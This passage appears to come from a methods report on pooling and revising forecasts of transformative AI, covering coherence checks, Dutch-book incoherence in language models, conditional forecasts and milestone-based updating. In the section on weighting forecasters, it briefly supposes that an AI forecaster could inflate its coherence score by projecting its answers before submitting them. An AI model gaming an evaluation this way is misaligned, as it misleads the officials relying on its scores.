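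The right choice depends on where the mistake was. A forecaster who chose 35% carelessly should lower it to 20%. One who had a recession in mind when choosing 35% but forgot about recessions when estimating the 8% should raise the 8% to 23%. Only projection guarantees a better score in every outcome, but the forecaster knows which number was the mistake. So the official should show forecasters the contradiction and the options, and use projection only for those who can't or won't revise.

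### Coherence checks in a 2026 economic study

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, checked coherence on a larger scale. Between October 2025 and February 2026, economists, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050. They gave an overall forecast for each economic measure and separate forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. The researchers flagged an answer if it broke any of seven rules:

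| What the rule compares | Reason for a flag |
|---|---|
| Overall forecast and the average implied by the scenarios | They differ by more than five times the overall forecast |
| Overall forecast and the range of the scenarios | The overall forecast is outside the range |
| Order of the scenarios | The moderate forecast is not between the slow and rapid ones |
| Direction of AI's effect | It is the opposite of what more than 85% of people forecast |
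| 2030 and 2050 | AI's effect changes direction |
| Size | The forecast is implausible, such as yearly growth above 30% |
| Unemployment and three types of employment | They add up to more than 100% |

A forecaster can break a rule without being incoherent. For example, they might expect AI to reduce employment at first and raise it later. The researchers therefore wanted mainly to catch typing errors and misunderstandings. They emailed the experts and superforecasters whose answers they had flagged, explained the problem and invited them to revise their answers, but did not require it. Those who spent substantial time on this could receive another $50. The researchers did not contact the public.

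They then excluded answers for only one reason, an overall forecast outside the range of that person's scenarios. The numbers of people in the main charts show how many were left:

| Group | In the final sample | Used for economic growth | Used for labour force participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 64 | 60 |
| AI experts | 52 | 47 | 47 |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 35 | 34 |
| Public | 401 | 261 | 226 |

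For economic growth, the charts leave out 7–10% of each expert group and 35% of the public. For labour force participation (the share of adults who have or are looking for work), they leave out 44% of the public. Only the experts had a chance to correct their mistakes, which exaggerates the difference between them and the public. Even so, an official who surveys the public with questions like these should expect a large share of the answers to contradict each other.

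The revisions and exclusions barely changed the results. Under rapid progress, the economists' median for yearly growth to 2030 fell from 3.5% to 3.3%, and the superforecasters' median for the late 2040s fell from 4.5% to 4.0%. No expert group's overall median for growth moved by more than 0.1 percentage points. Removing a few stray answers doesn't move a median much, so the checks mattered more for interpreting individual answers than for the headline figures.

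### Medians that should not add up

The study's first rule is lenient. Someone who forecast overall growth of 2.5% would break it only if their scenarios implied growth above 15% or below −10%. For labour force participation, where forecasts were around 60%, nobody could realistically break it.

The rule needs some leniency because the forecasts were medians, and the medians for separate scenarios don't have to average to the overall median. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 20% chance and expects yearly growth of about 12% if it happens and about 2% if it doesn't, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point in each case. The weighted average of the two medians is 4%, but the overall median is only about 2.2%, because four-fifths of the probability is close to 2%. A strict version of the rule would have flagged this forecaster even though their forecasts are coherent. Means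 do average correctly, and the overall mean here is 4%.

The overall median must still lie between the lowest and highest scenario medians. For any value below the lowest median, every scenario gives less than a 50% chance that growth will be that low, so any mixture of the scenarios must too. The rule the researchers used for exclusions is therefore a requirement of coherence, even for medians.

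Taking medians across people adds another discrepancy, as with the three forecasters whose medians totalled 90%. The study reported averages for the scenario probabilities, which add up to 100% for the economists (38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%), but medians for the economic forecasts. An official who multiplied those medians by the average probabilities would not generally get the published overall forecast, and should not treat the difference as an error.

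Other results only look contradictory. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study notes that economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress by 2030 and still forecast growth of 2.5%, close to the recent trend. No rule of probability connects those two numbers. The economists explained that new technologies take a long time to spread, that shortages of energy and chips could hold AI back, and that an ageing population and trade wars could offset some of the gains. They may be wrong, but the official would not be fixing a contradiction by raising their growth forecast to match the progress they expect.

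### How coherent AI forecasters are

An official can ask an AI system hundreds of related questions, far more than any expert would answer, so the system's contradictions are easier to measure than an expert's. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measure them with imaginary bets in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes money whatever happens, and one can be made against a set of probabilities only if they are incoherent. The guaranteed profit, as a share of the total stakes, therefore measures incoherence.

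In one of their examples, a model gave a stock's return a 40.0% chance of landing in one range, a 38.3% chance of landing in the next, and an 81.7% chance of landing in the two combined. The parts add up to only 78.3%. Someone who bet equal amounts on each part and against the combined range would be guaranteed a 1.1% profit. For the unemployment forecasts above, the guaranteed profit would be 5%.

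Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 14 such questions for each of 100 stock-day pairs, asking each question in a separate session. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2% for the most coherent model to 20% for the least coherent. The most coherent model produced more contradictions when it was asked about two stocks together or several days, or given a news headline about the company. Irrelevant details could increase incoherence tenfold.

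These results are a reason for caution when combining forecasts, since a forecast of transformative AI depends on many logically linked questions with a lot of background information. The official should test an AI forecaster on the full set of questions, including each event's opposite and the combinations that matter, instead of assuming that good answers to single questions will be consistent with each other.

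### Weighting forecasters by coherence

If careless thinking makes forecasts both incoherent and inaccurate, coherent forecasters deserve more weight. Weighting forecasters this way is attractive for transformative AI because we can measure their coherence before we know whether their forecasts were right.

The comparison of 15 models partly supports the idea. Rankings by coherence and by accuracy had a correlation of 0.91, though some models may have seen the outcomes during training, which could have distorted their accuracy scores. But the models differed much more in coherence than in accuracy. The guaranteed profit from betting against the least coherent model was nearly 100 times that from betting against the most coherent one, while the worst Brier score, 0.216, was less than 10% above the best, 0.197. Weighting models in inverse proportion to their incoherence would have given almost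 no influence to some that were only slightly less accurate.

A milder formula could give each forecaster a weight proportional to

e^(−d/k)

where *d* is the sum of the squared changes needed to repair their forecasts and *k* sets how severe the penalty is. Suppose one forecaster has a *d* of 0.0075, as in the unemployment example, and another has 0.03. With *k* = 0.03 their weights are 68% and 32%, and with *k* = 0.1 they are 56% and 44%. The official can't tell which is better without past outcomes, so the method needs a track record after all, although one number takes less data to estimate than a separate weight for everyone.

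Coherence scores are also comparable only if everyone answers the same questions, because extra questions can add contradictions but not remove them. An AI system could easily inflate its score by running its answers through a projection before submitting them, which would make it appear perfectly coherent but only slightly improve its accuracy. For forecasts of transformative AI, the official should keep equal weights and use incoherence as a reason to go back to the forecaster.

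### Conditional questions

Composing relies on conditional forecasts, such as the chance that costs fall quickly once AI matches top professionals. AI systems could supply these cheaply, but according to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that the systems of the time did significantly worse when a question contained an "if". Experts told Alexander in November 2026 that AI was probably still behind the best human forecasters on such questions, and that they expected gradual improvement.

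Conditional forecasts are hard to score in the real world because history happens only once. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *ForecastBench-Sim* by using simulated worlds. In one test, they let a computer play eight games of FreeCiv, a strategy game about competing civilisations, up to turn 60. They then continued each game 1,000 times with different random numbers to find the true probability of each event. They asked 24 models to forecast an event, revealed one fact about what happened after turn 60, and asked again.

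When the fact should have changed a forecast by more than five percentage points, the models moved in the right direction 86–94% of the time. But they often moved too far or not far enough, and on average the revised forecasts were no better than the originals. The table gives average squared distances from the true probability, so lower is better:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| 24 models, after learning the fact | 0.119 |
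| How often the event happened in other games, ignoring the fact | 0.064 |
| True probability of the event, ignoring the fact | 0.015 |

No model beat the second row. The last row suggests that most of the error came from misjudging the event initially, since even someone who ignored the fact could have scored 0.015. A model with a bad starting forecast can revise it sensibly and still be far off.

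The models did better when the condition was an action people had taken. In a simulated epidemic, Lee and colleagues asked models how many people would catch a disease if a quarter, half or nine-tenths of the population received a vaccine. All 23 models in the comparison beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine, but this is a low bar because a 95% effective vaccine obviously reduces infections. Without a vaccine, only seven of 24 models beat a standard set of epidemic equations. The researchers used the lowest reasoning setting where they could, so the models might do better at a higher setting.

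The difference between learning a fact and taking an action matters for policy. Suppose an official asks how likely high unemployment is in 2035 if the government restricts AI in 2030. The answer could be "very likely" even if restrictions protect jobs, because governments are more likely to restrict AI when unemployment is already rising. One possible solution, described by Alexander, is to add the other relevant facts to the question and change only the policy. Ten yes-or-no facts would produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a person but manageable for an AI. At least one company does something similar, though no study has tested how well it works. These linked forecasts would also need a coherence check, because Andrews and Sarkar's results worsened as questions became more closely connected.

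### Coherent forecasts that are wrong

Passing every coherence check is only weak evidence of accuracy. As Andrews and Sarkar point out, someone who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. The LEAP experts' FrontierMath forecasts for 2025 and 2030 were consistent with each other, but AI progress had overtaken both by September 2026. Coherence checks usually don't detect an error shared by related forecasts, because it shifts them all in the same direction.

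Repair can also do harm when the contradiction is between people who hold different theories. Suppose one group gives a Superhuman AI Researcher a 20% chance by 2029, and another gives TED-AI a 40% chance by the same year. TED-AI nearly implies a Superhuman AI Researcher, so 40% and 20% can't both stand. Projection would set both at 30%. But if the official asks each group for its missing forecast, the answers might be:

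| | Superhuman AI Researcher | TED-AI |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 20% | 5% |
| Second group | 60% | 40% |
| Average | 40% | 22.5% |
| Projection of the two original forecasts | 30% | 30% |

Neither group contradicts itself, and their averages are already coherent. Projection would have made TED-AI look too likely and the Superhuman AI Researcher not likely enough. It would also have implied that if either arrives by 2029, both do, which neither group believes. Projecting the forecasts for about 2050 from the survey of AI researchers carries the same risk. The "every task" and "every occupation" questions would both get a chance of roughly 35%, and an official who saw only that number would not know that the two wordings had produced such different answers.

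## Reporting the judgment and revising it as component forecasts resolve

Suppose that in January 2027 the official forecasts the target defined earlier, AI on general sale that outperforms professionals in the top 10% at nearly all non-physical work for at most five times the cost of human labour. The numbers below are invented but resemble published ones.

### A worked example

Two panels have forecast the target itself. Panel A consists of AI researchers, and Panel B of generalists with good forecasting records. Two trend models forecast only a milestone on the way to the target, AI that matches the top tenth of professionals on tasks with checkable answers. Both models extrapolate the same capability index. A survey of engineers covers two more milestones that the target requires.

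| Source | Event | Condition | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 | By end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | Target | Arrives before 2100 (80% chance) | 5% | 20% | 35% |
| Panel B | Target | None | 8% | 24% | 40% |
| Model 1 | Checkable tasks | No slowdown | 70% | 90% | 95% |
| Model 2 | Checkable tasks | No slowdown | 40% | 70% | 85% |
| Engineers | Open-ended work | None | 20% | 50% | 70% |
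| Engineers | Computing power cheap enough for the cost limit | None | 50% | 75% | 90% |

The official first removes the conditions from the forecasts. The official multiplies Panel A's figures by 0.8. The official sees a 10% chance of a pause that lasts past 2040, however fast AI would otherwise advance, and so multiplies the two models' figures by 0.9. Both models forecast the same milestone, so the official then averages their adjusted figures.

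| Forecast | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, Panel A | 4% | 16% | 28% |
| Target, Panel B | 8% | 24% | 40% |
| Checkable tasks, average of both models | 50% | 72% | 81% |
| Open-ended work | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| Cheap computing power | 50% | 75% | 90% |

The next step is to compose the three milestones. If they were independent, the chance of reaching all three by 2035 would be 0.72 × 0.50 × 0.75, or 27%. If a single common factor fixed all three dates, it would be 50%, the chance of the least likely one. A simple formula covers the cases in between:

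P = (1 − λ) × product of the three + λ × smallest of the three

Here λ runs from 0 for independence to 1 for complete dependence.

| Dependence between milestones | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (λ = 0.2) | 8% | 32% | 55% |
| Middle (λ = 0.5) | 12% | 39% | 61% |
| High (λ = 0.8) | 17% | 45% | 66% |

This assumes that a company would sell such an AI as soon as it could, which makes the figures slightly too high.

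The official now has three forecasts of the target, one from each panel and one from the milestones. Weighting the two panels and two models equally would give the milestone forecast half the total weight, since both models feed into it. But one mistake in the index would shift both models, so the official could treat them as a group and give each of the three forecasts a third of the weight.

| Weights | Dependence | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 |
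|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Low | 7% | 26% | 44% |
| Equal | High | 11% | 33% | 50% |
| Grouped | Low | 7% | 24% | 41% |
| Grouped | High | 10% | 28% | 45% |

For 2035, changing the assumed dependence moves the answer by five to seven percentage points, and changing the weights moves it by two to four. The grouping is also debatable, because if the panels' members mostly read the same news, the panels belong in one group too and the weights become equal again. The official chooses grouped weights and middle dependence, which gives 8% by 2030, 26% by 2035 and 43% by 2040.

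Dependence between the *sources'* errors is a separate matter that affects how far to trust the result. Suppose each of the four sources leads to a median date that typically misses by ten years, and the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.9. The grouped average typically misses by 6.8 years if every other pair has a correlation of 0.2, and by 8.9 years if that correlation is 0.7. Equal weights would give 7.0 and 8.9 years, so grouping barely improves accuracy here.

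The official finds one problem in the coherence check. Panel B gave open-ended work a 20% chance by 2035 but gave the target 24%, even though the target requires open-ended work. Taking the median for each question separately can produce this contradiction. The survey has closed, so the official can't ask the panel about it. Projection would set both numbers to 22% and lower the pooled forecast by less than a percentage point. The official leaves both numbers unchanged and reports the contradiction.

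Finally, the official removes one source at a time:

| Removed | Chance of the target by 2035 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 26% |
| Panel A | 31% |
| Panel B | 27% |
| Model 1 | 26% |
| Model 2 | 27% |
| Both models | 20% |

The milestone forecast needs at least one of the two trend models. Removing either one changes almost nothing, but removing both leaves only the panels, so the small effect of removing one is weak evidence of robustness. The engineers' forecast of open-ended work matters more than either model. If the target didn't require open-ended work, the pooled forecast would be 34%, so better evidence about that milestone would be more useful than a third trend model.

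### What the report should contain

Epidemiologists already have a checklist for publishing forecasts, which Pollett, Johansson and colleagues (2021) set out in *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*. A forecast of transformative AI needs at least the following:

| Item | In the example |
|---|---|
| Target and conditions | The full definition, who will judge it, and a note that the forecast allows for a pause |
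| Components | Every source's question, date and original figures, next to the converted ones |
| Pooling rule | Linear pool, a third each for Panel A, Panel B and the milestones |
| Assumed dependence | λ = 0.5, with 24% to 28% by 2035 if λ is between 0.2 and 0.8 |
| Spread across forecasters | 16% to 39% by 2035 across the three forecasts, and the range of individual answers within each panel |
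| Result with each source removed | 20% to 31% by 2035 |
| Contradictions left unrepaired | Panel B on open-ended work |

A table of panel medians would hide the disagreement within each panel, which Murphy and colleagues found to be wide among LEAP's experts.

Sarma and colleagues also propose triggers for reassessment, which are observable events that would require planners to revisit the forecast. They suggest two that would call longer timelines into question: AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, and AI that automates more than half of AI research. By November 2026 METR's measurements had reached about one working week, so the first trigger may be close. Sarma and colleagues also warn that yearly assessments will be too slow if transformative abilities arrive in the late 2020s.

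Their other complaint is that decision makers can't learn from a bare probability whether anything they do would change it. The official can partly answer this by giving the forecast with and without a pause. If a pause would affect only the first milestone, the milestone forecast for 2035 would be 40% without one instead of 39%. The official should be suspicious of such a small difference, because a real pause would probably also delay open-ended work, which the engineers may not have considered.

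### How far an early milestone should move the others

When a milestone arrives early, the forecaster has to decide how much of the surprise was particular to that milestone and how much applies to the rest. Let each milestone's surprise be its actual date minus its forecast date, and split it into two parts:

xᵢ = S + eᵢ

S is common to all the milestones and has variance *c*. The other part, eᵢ, belongs to one milestone and has variance *u*. After *k* milestones have arrived, their average surprise D has variance c + u/k, because averaging shrinks only the individual parts. The covariance between S and D is *c*. The best linear estimate of S is D multiplied by the covariance and divided by the variance:

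estimate of S = D × c/(c + u/k)

If half of the variance is shared, then c = u and the multiplier is k/(k + 1). One milestone that arrives early by *d* should move the forecasts for the others earlier by d/2. Four that are early by an average of *d* should move them by 0.8d, because four milestones are less likely than one to be early by luck alone. Actuaries have long used the same formula to decide how much a customer's claims should change the premium.

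| Shared part of the variance | One milestone | Two milestones | Four milestones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25d | 0.40d | 0.57d |
| 50% | 0.50d | 0.67d | 0.80d |
| 75% | 0.75d | 0.86d | 0.92d |

The shared part is the correlation between milestone surprises. Too few AI milestones have resolved to estimate it well, so the official should try at least two values.

In the worked example, the median date for checkable tasks is about the end of 2030. Suppose AI reaches that milestone at the end of 2028, two years early. With half of the variance shared, the forecasts for the other two milestones move one year earlier, so the median for open-ended work goes from the end of 2035 to the end of 2034. Linear interpolation between the original figures then gives open-ended work a 54% chance by 2035 and cheap computing power a 78% chance. With λ still at 0.5, the milestone forecast rises from 39%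 to 48%, and the pooled forecast from 26% to 29%. Keeping λ at 0.5 makes both results slightly too high, because part of the common factor is now known. The official should also ask the panels again, because they answered before AI reached the milestone.

The uncertainty should usually shrink too. If the milestone dates share half of their variance, one resolved milestone cuts the standard deviation of each remaining date by 13%, and four cut it by 23%. Forecasters can't count on this in practice. When a reader asked the AI Futures Project whether a year of new data should narrow its forecast, the project replied that it should on average, but that the uncertainty could easily grow. If progress looks slower than expected, the remaining probability spreads over more years.

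### Counting the milestones that have not arrived

The formula is reliable only if the forecaster doesn't choose milestones because they have already arrived. The first milestones to arrive mostly came sooner than expected, so a sample of them will look early even if every forecast was sound.

Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, demonstrated this by simulating a forecaster who knew the exact chance of each of 100,000 events. Judged only on outcomes known so far, the forecaster's probabilities appeared too low, and the error disappeared only once every deadline had passed. Lehmann also examined 2,018 resolved Metaculus questions. Only 35 had deadlines after the data were collected, but including them raised the frequency of "yes" outcomes at a given forecast probability by about 1.5 percentage points.

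The effect can be much larger for AI milestones, because many deadlines are still ahead. Suppose the official has ten milestones, each forecast for the start of 2030 with a standard deviation of two years. Even if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, about three milestones should arrive by the start of 2029, and those three will be 2.3 years early on average. Putting those three into the formula, with half of the variance shared, would move the forecasts for the other seven earlier by 1.7 years.

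The seven unmet milestones are evidence as well, because none of them was more than a year early. To include them, the official weighs each possible value of the shared surprise S by

prior(S) × Π f(xᵢ − S) × Π [1 − F(now − S)]

The first product covers the milestones that have arrived and uses *f*, the probability density of the individual part. The second covers those that haven't and uses the chance that each would still be unmet today, where F is the cumulative version of *f* and "now" is −1 year, measured from the forecast date. The most likely shift is then four or five months instead of 1.7 years.

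An official who doesn't want to do this calculation can set checkpoints in advance. At the start of each year, they compare the number of milestones reached with the number the forecasts implied. If three of the ten have been reached, as these forecasts implied, there is little reason to revise. Lehmann recommends scoring only forecasts whose deadlines have passed or, better, collecting a probability for every year, so that there is always something to score.

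Sorting forecasts by outcome causes the same trouble, though less obviously. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) warns against dividing forecasts into short-range and long-range by when the event happened. The short-range group would fill up with events that came surprisingly early, and the long-range group with events that came late. The official should sort by the deadline in the question.

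### Revisions by the AI Futures Project

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project published a revision with unusually clear reasons. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They listed four main changes:

1. They switched to the new version of METR's time-horizon test.
2. They added results for three recent models, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.
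3. They shortened their estimates of the current doubling time of the horizon, from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland).
4. Kokotajlo lowered the 80% time horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 was so impressive.

The first three all concern one data series, so they should count as one piece of evidence. The fourth is a judgement about what the series means. A rough calculation separates the two for Kokotajlo. If the 80% horizon starts at 1.5 hours and a working year has 2,000 hours, three years of work is 12 doublings away:

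| Assumptions | Wait at a constant doubling time |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 5.5 months, three years needed | 66 months |
| Doubling every 4 months, three years needed | 48 months |
| Doubling every 4 months, one year needed | 42 months |

About three-quarters of the change comes from the faster doubling. The project's actual model lets progress speed up, so its dates moved less than this. Separating the causes is still useful because a reader who trusts METR's data but not Kokotajlo's impression of one model could accept most of the revision.

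They also mentioned evidence from outside the model. Anthropic's coding tool had reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release, and some researchers at AI companies were repeating predictions of even earlier dates. They gave the researchers' predictions little weight, noting that many others expected slower progress.

The project's other method of revision is to grade *AI 2027* against events and adjust the remaining dates. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared 15 numerical predictions with outcomes. Across all 15, progress averaged 75% of the scenario's pace (the median was 84%). But seven predictions were about computing power, which they considered less central, so they averaged within categories before combining them and got 58–66%. Grouping the predictions therefore changed the grade by more than many months of new data could.

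By August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the pace at roughly 70–90%, depending on the measures and the averaging method. At that pace, full coding automation would arrive between March and October 2027.

Some of the rise may come from a change in what they graded. In August they dropped older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. For one of these, *AI 2027* predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85%, but it reached only 74.5%. Older predictions are less informative about the current pace, but removing one where progress was slower than predicted makes overall progress look faster. It would be better to settle the list of predictions and the averaging method before any results are in.

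Even a fair grade needs interpretation. Dividing the remaining time by the pace so far treats the whole shortfall as shared, whereas the revision formula would carry over only part of it. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the period from coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo further adjusted this range to mid-2028 through mid-2030 because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly.

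A pace below 100% also doesn't show that their median forecasts were too early. Todd points out that *AI 2027* described the course of events they thought most likely, which came earlier than their medians. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the event will usually come later than the single most likely date.

Revisions should be hard to predict. If the official expects next month's forecast to be higher, today's forecast should already be higher. The project's dates moved later during 2025 and then earlier in April, August and November 2026. Three moves in the same direction would happen by chance a quarter of the time, so these three are only weak evidence that each revision was too small.

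Small revisions by everyone and large revisions in opposite directions can change a panel's average by the same amount, so the official should publish the share of participants who made large revisions in each direction along with the average. For example, 264 LEAP experts and superforecasters rated AI's impact by 2040 twice, nine months apart, and the averages rose by less than half a level. But the Forecasting Research Institute reports that 15% of participants raised their rating by more than a full level and 11% lowered it by as much.

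### Scoring a forecast before its target resolves

Because the target itself gives almost no feedback for years, the official has to score the components and other nearer questions.

Questions that resolve sooner are useful only if their answers would change the forecast of the target. Suppose the official sees a 30% chance that AI completes half the projects on a test of freelance work by the end of 2028. A "yes" would raise the chance of the target by 2035 from 26% to 45%, and a "no" would lower it to 18%. The forecast's expected squared error is 0.26 × 0.74, or 0.192, before the answer and 0.178 after it. Learning the answer would therefore remove about 8% of the uncertainty, which is quite a lot for a single question.

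*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) used a measure of this kind to look for good questions about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The researchers interviewed 24 experts and skilled forecasters, turned the answers into 75 questions, and asked eight superforecasters how each outcome would change their views. Among questions resolving by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Even so, the best new question had only 6.3% of the largest possible value, compared with 0.3% for the best popular one. The ranking could easily change because it rests on only eight people, and nobody yet knows whether the superforecasters will revise their views as they said they would.

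As with skill weights, success on nearer questions may not carry over to the target. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, argues that even excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. The best evidence so far comes from a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. On the 38 questions that had resolved, accuracy had almost no correlation with participants' views on long-term risks. Short-term scores therefore can't settle which long-term views to believe, though the result doesn't show that accuracy fails to carry over, since the long-term outcomes are still unknown.

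The same tournament suggests that forecasting skill may not even carry over between subjects. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, but on four questions about AI progress, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 25%, compared with 10% for superforecasters. The official should therefore score AI forecasters on AI questions, preferably ones close to the target, such as questions about paid office work.

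The median forecast in the tournament was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was no evidence that it beat a simple extrapolation of current trends. A pooled AI forecast should also be compared with such an extrapolation. If it can't beat a trend line on next year's questions, the official has little reason to trust its more complicated parts at longer range. Beating the trend line would support the component forecasts, but it wouldn't confirm the weights, the assumed dependence or the links to the target. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, which will show whether people who were accurate over two or three years are also accurate over eight.
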